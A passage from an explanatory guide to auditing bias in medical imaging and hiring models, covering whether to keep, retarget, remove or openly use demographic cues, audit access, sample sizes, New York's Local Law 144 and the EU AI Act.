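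The company or hospital has four options. It can keep the cue and justify it, which makes sense if the cue reveals something real that older methods missed. It can change the target, the outcome the model learns to predict, if the cue is only useful because the target is biased. It can remove the cue, which is the obvious choice if the cue is a shortcut. Or, where the law allows, it can give the model the protected attribute openly and control how the model uses it.

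### Keeping the cue

Black Americans with knee arthritis report more pain than other patients whose X-rays look equally bad. The extra pain might come from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or standard X-ray grading might miss some of the damage. To find out, Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict patients' reported pain from their X-rays.

They used X-rays of 4,172 Americans who had the disease or were at high risk of it, and kept 1,295 of these people for testing. Patients rated their pain on a 100-point scale.

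| What the comparison controls for | Pain gap between Black and other patients | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.6 points | |
| Standard X-ray grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| The network's score | 6.1 points | 43% |

An auditor should be suspicious of this result. Networks can infer race from X-rays, and Black patients report more pain, so a network could predict pain partly by inferring race. Controlling for its score would then shrink the racial gap in pain without showing anything about knees. But Pierson and colleagues found that the score still predicted pain after they controlled for race, income and education, and its coefficient fell only from 0.94 to 0.83. The score also predicted pain better than the standard grade within each racial, income and education group.

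These checks show that the network did more than infer race, but some racial signal could still inflate the 43%. Another experiment gives a more cautious estimate, using a network trained without any Black patients. That network could hardly have learned that Black patients report more pain, yet it explained about a fifth of the gap, 2.3 times as much as the standard grade did. Networks trained on equally large samples that included Black patients explained 4.9 times as much as the standard grade on average. The researchers credit the diversity of the training data, since the standard grade came from studies of white British populations decades earlier, but inferred race could also account for some of the difference.

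Even a fifth of the gap is a good reason to keep the cue, because removing it would hurt the patients whom anti-discrimination law is meant to protect. Pierson and colleagues simulated a rule that offers surgery to people with severe pain and severe damage. When the network's score replaced the standard grade as the measure of damage, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%.

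Nobody has named the cue. Features that radiologists already record explain 73% of the variation in the score, and heat maps confirmed only that the network was looking at the knee. The case for using the score therefore rests on tests of its predictions. It predicts pain among people of the same race, and it also works at new sites. When the researchers left one of the five study sites out of the training data and tested the network there, it explained an average of 31% of the racial gap in pain, against 7% for the standard grade. But the score explains only 16% of the variation in pain between patients (the grade explains 10%), and the study did not test whether the extra patients would benefit from surgery.

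A company that wants to keep a proxy should have evidence of the same kind. It should also have looked for a less discriminatory alternative, since a cue is hard to defend as necessary if another model performs as well without it.

### Changing the target

Pierson and colleagues' choice of training target mattered as much as their choice of cue, because a network trained only to reproduce the standard grade would have learned its omissions too.

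Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a model whose problem was its target. The model helped decide which patients should get extra care, and it used health spending to represent need. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* cites the study as evidence that such a measure can put Black patients at a disadvantage. This happens if the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients.

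Suppose two patients are equally ill, but the first finds it harder to get appointments. The first patient's care costs $6,000 a year and the second's costs $9,000. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the second patient higher. If the programme accepts everyone above $8,000, only the second patient gets help.

An accuracy test would not detect this fault, because the predictions are correct. Removing race from the inputs might not help much either, since the first patient's record of fewer appointments would still predict a lower cost. A better target, such as the number of serious illnesses a patient has, makes the proxy less useful for prediction.

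The new target needs checking too. A doctor has to see a patient to diagnose an illness, so people who rarely see a doctor will have fewer illnesses on record. Reported pain has a different weakness, because people may use the pain scale differently. It makes sense to compare several targets to see how each would change the ranking of the groups. The auditor should do this before removing anything, because a repair that preserves accuracy on a biased target also preserves the bias.

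### Removing the cue

Removing a cue makes the most sense when a matched test has shown that it is a shortcut rather than an overlap with real signs of disease. The simplest method is to rebalance the training data so that the attribute no longer predicts the outcome. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compares this with more complex methods.

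One of their tests used chest X-rays from CheXpert, with effusion as the diagnosis and sex as the shortcut. They chose the training images so that sex predicted the diagnosis in 95% of them, then tested the models on images in which the link was reversed. Rebalancing meant showing the model the rare combinations more often. The elaborate methods split the model's internal features into two parts, *z*₁ for the disease and *z*₂ for sex, and trained the network to minimise

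prediction error + *λ* × dependence between *z*₁ and *z*₂.

The number *λ* sets how much weight training gives to separating the two. Müller and Berens measured dependence in several ways, including distance correlation and mutual information, which can both detect non-linear links. They also tried adversarial training, in which the network learns features that a second classifier cannot use to predict sex.

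| Training method | AUC for effusion with the link reversed | Accuracy in reading sex from the disease features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.46 | 85% |
| Adversarial | 0.64 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 76% |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 67% |
| Rebalancing and distance correlation | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 52% |

The ordinary model did slightly worse than guessing. Rebalancing restored nearly all of the lost performance in about two minutes of training, while the mutual-information method took 52 minutes and diagnosed no better. Rebalancing worked even though it left sex fairly easy to predict from the features.

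A company should therefore try rebalancing first, though this requires knowing the attribute for every training case. Müller and Berens also warn that a model can switch to another shortcut after losing the first. A 95% link is extreme, and the benefits were generally smaller when they trained models on data with weaker links.

FAIR-Path is a removal method for models that diagnose cancer from tissue slides. Caruso's *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples* describes the study behind it, which a team led from Harvard Medical School published in December 2025. The team tested four models on slides covering 20 cancer types and found unequal accuracy by race, sex or age in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. For example, the models had trouble distinguishing lung cancer subtypes in African American patients and in men.

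The team found three likely causes. Some groups supplied fewer slides, and some cancers are rarer in certain groups, so the models had fewer examples to learn from. The models also seemed to identify the type of cancer by detecting mutations that drive it, which works less well in groups where those mutations are less common. Such a mutation is a real sign of disease, so removing everything related to it could make the diagnosis worse.

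FAIR-Path instead trains the model to emphasise differences between cancers and play down differences between demographic groups. Caruso reports that this reduced the disparities by around 88%. A review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, gives the figure as "up to 88.5%", which would make it a best case. A disparity can shrink because accuracy rose for the worse-served group or fell for the better-served one, so a hospital should ask for each group's accuracy before and after FAIR-Path was applied.

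Removal does little harm to a model's performance when few features help to predict both the attribute and the diagnosis. *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* examined a model that predicts where in the body a cancer began from written pathology reports. The researchers deleted the few internal features that helped to predict both the site and the patient's race. The model's F1 changed by at most 1.1 percentage points for white, Black and Asian patients. The results for smaller groups varied too much to show whether the same was true for them.

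Removing information about race may also leave the disparity where it was. When Sutariya and Petersen cropped and masked chest X-rays, they also measured the average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups. These are their results on CheXpert:

| Preparation | AUC for race | AUC for diagnosis | Average racial gap in diagnostic AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.078 |
| Evening out local contrast | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.071 |
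| Cropping to the lungs | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.068 |
| Blacking out everything else | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.079 |

Blacking out the surroundings removed the most information about race but did not narrow the gap, while evening out the contrast narrowed it slightly without removing any of that information. Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping, but the case for it is weak because it did not narrow the gap on new MIMIC-CXR patients.

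### Repairs that fail at another hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, used six methods to train 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on X-rays from five other collections. On MIMIC-CXR itself, ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had a gap of about 20 percentage points in missed diagnoses between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. Several methods closed this gap with little loss of AUC.

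The repairs did not reliably carry over to the other collections. For each of 16 combinations of a diagnosis and an attribute, the researchers correlated the models' fairness on the original collection with their fairness on the others. The correlation was 0.98 for effusion and age, so the fairest models on the original collection were also the fairest on the others. But it was negative in five combinations and weakly positive in three more.

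A model that is fair at one hospital can become unfair at another. A model trained on CheXpert wrongly classified ill men and ill women as healthy at almost the same rate. On MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a different hospital, this error became 3.9 percentage points more common for women and 0.8 points more common for men.

Yang and colleagues then asked how a developer with data from only one hospital should choose a model for use elsewhere. Choosing models whose features revealed least about the demographic attribute led to smaller fairness gaps elsewhere than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital. Among the training methods, adversarial removal did best. This is the strongest evidence in favour of removing demographic information from medical models.

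### How removal can create a new bias

*Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for the opposite conclusion. Many diseases are more common in one group than another. Suppose that 30% of group A and 10% of group B have a disease. If a model's features contain no information about group membership, their distribution is the same in both groups, so the model must flag the same share of each group, say 20%. It then misses at least a third of the ill people in group A, and at least half of the people it flags in group B are healthy.

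No amount of training can avoid this. If *e* is the share of wrong decisions in a group and *π* is the share of its members who are ill, then

*e*A + *e*B ≥ |*π*A − *π*B|.

Here the two error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points, and one group may bear all of it.

A less drastic method removes the group differences separately among the ill and among the healthy. The model can then still flag more people in group A, but its rates of missed cases and false alarms are the same in both groups. However, a positive result is no longer equally likely to be right in both groups. If the model detects 80% of the ill and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy, a positive result is right 77% of the time in group A and 47% of the time in group B. If the ill members of one group tend to be sicker, the method can also hide that difference by making their features look like the other group's.

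Parikh and colleagues tested both methods on five tables of personal data and two chest X-ray tasks. They discarded half of one group's positive cases to widen the difference between groups. The table shows the gap in error rates between groups.

| Data | Ordinary training | Removal across everyone | Removal within each outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Dutch dataset | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
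| Communities and crime | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Taiwanese credit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| X-ray, fluid in the lungs | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| X-ray, enlarged heart | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Removing the cue across everyone widened the gap in four of the five tables and lowered the AUC by 0.07 to 0.19. On the X-rays, it narrowed the gap and lowered the AUC by only 0.01, but it worsened calibration, which is how well predicted risks match actual rates. For fluid in the lungs, the average prediction missed the true rate by different amounts for the two sexes, and that difference rose from 1 to 10 percentage points.

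The X-ray results count less strongly against removal than the paper's general argument does, possibly because removal was incomplete. Probes could still predict sex from the X-ray features with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.64, compared with 0.52 to 0.58 for the attributes in the tables. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found benefits because their methods also removed only some of the information. They recommend keeping only as much of it as accurate and fair prediction needs.

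This largely reconciles them with Yang and colleagues, whose best models still contained some demographic information, though less than the others. The two studies also agree about the drawback. Among Yang and colleagues' models for deciding whether an X-ray is normal, those with smaller gaps in error rates between age groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration (correlation −0.85).

Which drawback matters more depends on how people use the model. If it only sorts X-rays into urgent and routine, equal rates of missed disease probably justify some loss of calibration. If a doctor reads the score as a probability and weighs it against the risks of treatment, poor calibration could lead to the wrong treatment. Removal within each outcome is nearly always the better of the two methods. Its equal error rates also hold if the disease becomes more or less common, provided that ill and healthy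 patients look the same as before, which may not be true at a new hospital with different machines.

### Using the attribute openly

Removal tries to hide the attribute from the model. Ghili and colleagues avoid omitted variable bias by doing the opposite, which they call "train then mask". Suppose that past decisions depended on a legitimate cue *x*, with a weight of 0.4, and on a protected attribute *s*, with a weight of 0.3. Suppose also that *s* rises by 0.5 on average for each unit of *x*. A linear model trained without *s* gives *x* a weight of

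0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55,

of which 0.15 is proxy. Training on both *x* and *s* restores the weights of 0.4 and 0.3. Once everybody gets the same value of *s*, only the 0.4 on *x* can separate one person from another. The builders then adjust the cut-off to make the decisions as accurate as possible.

Two applicants who differ by two units of *x* would be 1.1 points apart under the model trained without *s* and 0.8 points apart under the masked one.

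On the Adult income data, a linear model given sex as an input predicted a high income for a larger share of men than women, with a gap of 17.0 percentage points. Leaving sex out reduced the gap only to 16.3 points. Training with sex and then masking it reduced the gap to 9.2 points, while accuracy fell only from 82.5% to 82.3%.

Masking does not force the groups to have equal results, which can be an advantage. Ghili and colleagues imagine a college that admits three of four applicants from a protected group and two of four from the other group. The college rejected one protected applicant while admitting someone from the other group with identical qualifications, even though it admitted the protected group at a higher rate. A method that equalised admission rates would make things worse for the protected group. Masking would correct the unequal treatment, though it might widen the difference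 in admission rates.

If past discrimination affected *x* itself, for instance by keeping women out of the jobs that give experience, the weight of 0.4 still carries that discrimination forward, and no algorithm can fix this.

In medicine, it is often reasonable to use the attribute in the decision as well. Yang and colleagues point out that sex is a direct cause of breast cancer risk, so a model should rely on it as much as its true effect warrants. They are more cautious about race, which may affect disease indirectly through wealth, in ways that vary by place and over time. Using the attribute openly also lets a doctor see it and avoid counting it twice.

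### Legal obstacles and unnamed cues

Outside medicine, the law often rules out open use, as it did for the corrected model in the fintech audit. In the EU, open use can count as direct discrimination. Masking is easier to defend because two people who differ only in the attribute get the same decision. But builders still have to train the model on the attribute, and many lenders don't let them see it.

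The data may not exist either. A lender that has to estimate race from surnames and addresses will get a noisy version of *s*. Training then tends to underestimate the weight on *s*, and some of the missing effect moves back to *x*. The weight on *x* ends up between 0.4 and 0.55, and the lender can't easily tell where.

Unnamed cues are harder to handle because the pixels of a photograph already contain *s*. Suppose that *s* always equals 0.5*x*. Weights of 0.4 on *x* and 0.3 on *s* then make the same predictions as weights of 0.55 and 0. Nothing in training favors the first pair, and if training produces the second, masking *s* doesn't change the predictions. Sex is so easy to read from a retinal photograph that a network could get it from the pixels and put little weight on a separate column for sex, even if the builders supplied one.

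Ghili and colleagues compared masking in simple and complex models by counting how often a model ranked two people from the same group in the opposite order from a model with all the information. On the income data, masking reduced these reversals from 1.6% of pairs to zero for the linear model, but only from 8.3% to 5.8% for a neural network.

The nearest equivalent for an integrated model is to edit its internal features, as Karvonen and Marks did when they moved the model's representation of every job candidate to the midpoint between two groups. The builder can check that a named cue's weight has returned to 0.4, but an unnamed cue has no weight to inspect, so the auditor has to repeat the reliance tests on the edited model.

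### A decision sequence for one case

Suppose a hospital has a model that estimates heart risk from retinal photographs. An audit has found that its scores rely on the patient's sex and on which of two cameras took the photograph. The results below are invented, but the order of the steps would suit other cases.

1. Check the target. The model learned to predict which patients doctors had sent to a heart specialist. If doctors are slower to refer women with the same symptoms, the model will underrate women's risk. The hospital replaces the target with heart attacks and strokes over the next five years.
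2. Decide whether the attribute may count. Sex affects heart risk and doctors already consider it, so it may. An employer who wanted the same score to screen applicants would have to stop here.
3. If the attribute may count, take it from the records. A model can misjudge sex from a retina, especially a diseased one, while the hospital knows nearly every patient's sex. It trains a simple model on age, sex and blood pressure, which reaches an AUC of 0.72. Adding the photograph raises this to 0.75.
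4. Test whether the photograph helps among similar patients. In pairs matched on age, sex and camera, the photograph alone has an AUC of 0.60, so it contains other information about the heart. If the AUC had been 0.50, the hospital would have used the simple model.
5. Remove the shortcut. One camera is in a ward for sicker patients. The hospital rebalances the training data so that heart disease is equally common with both cameras, then retrains the model and repeats the matched test.
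6. Compare the old and new models for each sex and age group, looking at missed cases, false alarms and calibration. The hospital rejects any version that closes a gap only by making the better-served group worse off.
7. Test the chosen model on recent patients at every hospital that will use it. One of them has a third type of camera, and there the model misses far more cases in women than in men. That hospital uses the simple model until it has enough photographs of its own to retrain on.

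The first hospital uses three of the remedies. It has changed the target, uses patients' sex openly and has removed the camera cue. It also keeps a retinal cue that nobody can name, which it justifies with the evidence from the matched pairs.

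## Judging whether an audit is sufficient

The hospital in this example could run every test itself. A buyer, regulator or court more often receives someone else's report and has to decide whether to rely on it. They can start by checking how much access the auditor had to the model, because this limits what the tests can show.

### What each level of access permits

| Access | What the auditor can do | What remains unanswered |
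|---|---|---|
| Scores and real outcomes | Compare groups' selection and error rates, and run the score-only test on matched cases | Whether changing a cue would change a decision |
| Ability to submit new inputs | Run matched applications, and swap or mask parts of an image | Whether the model relies on cues that nobody thought to vary |
| Internal features | Train probes, erase attributes, and test for a shortcut or an overlap | How the model came to use the cue, and whether different training would prevent it |
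| Training data with attribute labels | Retrain on balanced data and search for alternatives | Whether the model uses attributes that nobody recorded, and how it will work on new people |

An audit that looks only at a model's scores can miss its reliance on an attribute. Suppose a hiring model takes five points off women's scores but adds five points for a certificate that every woman and no man in the data holds. Men and women then have the same selection rate. An auditor who can submit new inputs would find the penalty by changing only the applicant's sex.

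Most of these tests also require data on each person's race, sex or age. An auditor with full access to a network but no record of race cannot train a probe for race. Matched applications are an exception, because the auditor chooses the attribute when writing them.

Companies often refuse auditors deeper access to their models to protect trade secrets. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point to a compromise in which the auditor can run any test through the company's interface without seeing the model's weights. They also found that published audits of hiring tools did not usually state what access the auditor had. Readers should ask what access the auditor had and reject any conclusion it cannot support. For example, an auditor who saw only the model's scores can report finding no gap in selection rates between men and women, but cannot conclude that the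 model does not use sex.

A company can also make an after-the-fact explanation of a model's decisions conceal a proxy.

### Showing that a fairer model could exist

Limited access is a particular problem in American disparate-impact cases because the worker may have to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists. A lender can look for one by training many candidate models, but a rejected applicant rarely has the computing power or data to do so, and the developer may refuse to share the model or its training data.

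*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the applicant train only small models and use them to estimate what a large one could achieve. A curve called the Pareto frontier plots the lowest prediction error that a model of a given size can reach for each gap between groups. If the company's model lies well above this curve, a model of the same size could be fairer without being less accurate.

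Their main result is a formula for this curve. In simplified form,

lowest error = *B*(*N*, *D*) + *h*(gap),

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and *D* is the number of training examples. Making the model larger or adding data lowers *B*, which moves the whole curve down without changing its shape. The applicant can therefore find the shape with small models and calculate how far the curve would drop for a large one. The formula has seven constants to estimate, so as few as seven small models might be enough.

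As an invented example, suppose the best small models with a gap of 5 percentage points have an error of 0.50 with 1 million parameters and 0.45 with 4 million. If the avoidable part of the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters, the total error is 0.40 + 0.10/√*N*, with *N* in millions. A model with 100 million parameters and the same gap should then have an error of 0.41. If the company's model is that size and has an error of 0.43 and a gap of 12 points, a model with a lower error and a smaller gap probably exists.

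The company would have to hand over a small sample of its training data and say roughly how large the model is and how much data it learned from. Both sides should already have test data from earlier in the case. The applicant would also need to know the race or sex of the people in these samples.

The method is promising but far from ready for court. Cen and colleagues tested it only on artificial data, with 10,000 cases described by 20 numbers each, and they trained far more than seven models. They call the method conservative because an applicant's small models will rarely be the best possible, but the extrapolation can also be too optimistic, for example if the applicant trains the 4-million model more carefully than the 1-million one. The prediction also depends on the assumed rate of improvement. In the paper's simulations, an exponent of 0.7 fitted the effect of model size well. Using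 it instead of the square root (an exponent of 0.5) would raise the predicted error in the example from 0.41 to 0.42, halving the apparent advantage.

### How many people a test needs

An audit can also miss a gap because it covers too few people. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between selection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.85 [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

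people. For rates of 30% and 27%, that is 7.85 × 0.4071 / 0.0009, or about 3,550.

| Selection rates | Ratio of the rates | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 27% | 0.90 | 3,550 |
| 30% and 24% | 0.80 | 860 |
| 30% and 18% | 0.60 | 195 |

Readers learn very little from a report of "no significant difference" between two groups of 200. If the observed rates are 30% and 27%, the confidence interval for the difference runs from about 6 points in favour of the second group to 12 points against it.

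Small groups make this much harder. Suppose a minority makes up 2% of applicants and the comparison group 60%. The comparison group's rate is known precisely, so the auditor needs only about 1,780 people from the minority to detect the 3-point gap, but getting that many still requires 89,000 applicants in total. If half of each group is female, testing women from the minority against men from the comparison group would require 178,000. An employer with 5,000 applicants would have 100 people from the minority, enough to reliably detect only a fall from 30% to about 19%.

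Testing more combinations also produces more false alarms. Seven racial or ethnic categories and two sexes make 14 combinations. If an auditor compares the most selected combination with each of the other 13, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 49%. Correcting for this raises the number of people needed by about three-quarters.

Auditors can avoid much of this problem by using matched applications, because they can write as many as the test needs. When an audit uses real decisions about small groups, its report should give the confidence interval and the smallest gap the audit could have detected.

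### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the first law in the world to require companies to carry out and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers who use an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

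An audit under Local Law 144 reports impact ratios, like those lenders use, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Each ratio compares a group's selection rate with that of the most selected group. Under the federal four-fifths rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination, but the law does not require any particular result. It also doesn't require the auditor to test whether the tool relies on a proxy, so a report can comply with the law and leave most of an auditor's questions about tacit cues unanswered.

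For tools that give scores, the audit compares the shares of each group above the median score, whatever cut-off the employer uses, which can hide a large gap at the employer's cut-off. Suppose two groups of equal size have bell-shaped scores with the same spread and averages a quarter of a standard deviation apart. About 55% of one group and 45% of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top 10%, the rates are 12.2% and 7.8%, a ratio of 0.64.

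Gerchick and colleagues searched for every audit published up to early November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. This doesn't prove that the other companies broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other judgements. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them.

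Many of the published audits had serious gaps. The law allows auditors to leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and this often excluded Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. Some auditors used invented test data. At least one generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results provide no evidence about the tool. In 83% of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing.

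Missing demographic data can greatly change an audit's result. Suppose a tool selects 30 of 100 applicants known to be Black and one in three applicants from the group with the highest selection rate. The ratio of the two rates is 0.90. The race of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the Black selection rate would be 30/150 and the ratio 0.60. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.60. Gerchick and colleagues calculated these limits wherever they could and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The test is deliberately extreme, and they accept that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the rest, the share fell to 28%.

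Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the reviewers' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had checked 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the reviewers found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The commissioner at the time had told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had been given no new resources for the law and had received few complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

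This may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department promised to follow most of the Comptroller's recommendations and now has a new commissioner, a larger budget and a research division. But waiting for complaints will never work well for tacit cues, since rejected applicants can't see what the tool responded to. Hiring tools need something like the routine inspections that Black and colleagues describe in lending, which examiners can carry out even when nobody suspects discrimination.

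### The EU AI Act

In the European Union, data protection law restricts auditors' use of sensitive data, a category that includes ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. The EU's AI Act makes an exception for detecting bias, and an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 widened it, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

DLA Piper explains that the exception lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data only as far as strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. An auditor looking for tacit cues has a good argument for using real data, because nobody can check whether synthetic data reproduces a cue they cannot name. The audit report should record that argument. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) objects that the amendment weakens or complicates the safeguards on sensitive data, so the report should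 also state who had access to the data.

The same amendment postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk AI, which include checking training data for bias. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, the lack of an AI Act requirement isn't evidence that a seller's model is fair, and EU discrimination law already applies.

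### When an audit expires

Some changes to a model or its use mean that the auditor has to repeat part or all of the audit:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retraining or fine-tuning | All the tests, even if accuracy has not changed |
| New cut-off or prompt | Selection rates, error rates and matched tests |
| New hospital, region or pool of applicants | Reliance tests and error rates, using local people |
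| New scanner, camera or image-processing software | Reliance tests on images from the new equipment, if possible with old and new images of the same patients |

An annual audit deadline like New York's is useful because populations can change gradually without anyone noticing. It isn't enough by itself, since a company could retrain its model the day after the audit. Employers also don't always meet the deadline. Of 25 audit reports from 2023, Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13. Most reports also lacked a version number or anything else that would show whether the tool had changed between audits.

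A customer who rents a model may not be told when the supplier updates it. To check, the customer can submit the same few hundred inputs every week and compare the scores. If identical inputs normally get identical scores, a different score means that the model or the software around it has changed, and the old audit may no longer apply.

### What an audit report must state

If the report lacks any item below, the reader should send it back. The reader should reject the report's conclusions if the test data don't represent the people the model judges, if the groups were too small to reveal a gap that matters, or if the model has been retrained since the audit.

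If the residual test leaves a large share of the model's signal unnamed, that alone is no reason to reject the report.

1. The model's version, its cut-off or prompt, and the decision it is used for.
2. The attributes tested and the standard for an illegitimate cue, with the date on which the auditor wrote it down.
3. The auditor's level of access, who paid for the audit, and whether the company could change the report.
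4. Where the test cases came from, when they were collected, and whom the auditor left out.
5. How the auditor determined each person's race, sex or age, how many records lacked this information, and how much the missing records could change the results.
6. The number of people in each group and combination of groups, and the smallest gap the test could reliably detect.
7. Selection rates at the real cut-off, error rates and calibration for each group, with confidence intervals.
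8. Which probes the auditor used to test for presence, and which controls.
9. How the auditor tested for reliance, which variables the matched tests controlled for, and which they could not.
10. The names proposed for any cues, how the auditor tested those names, and the share of the model's signal that remains unnamed.
11. Which alternative models the company or auditor tried, and how each compared in accuracy and fairness.
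12. All the tests the auditor ran, including those that failed or gave unclear results.
13. Which changes would require a new audit, and the latest date for repeating it if nothing changes.
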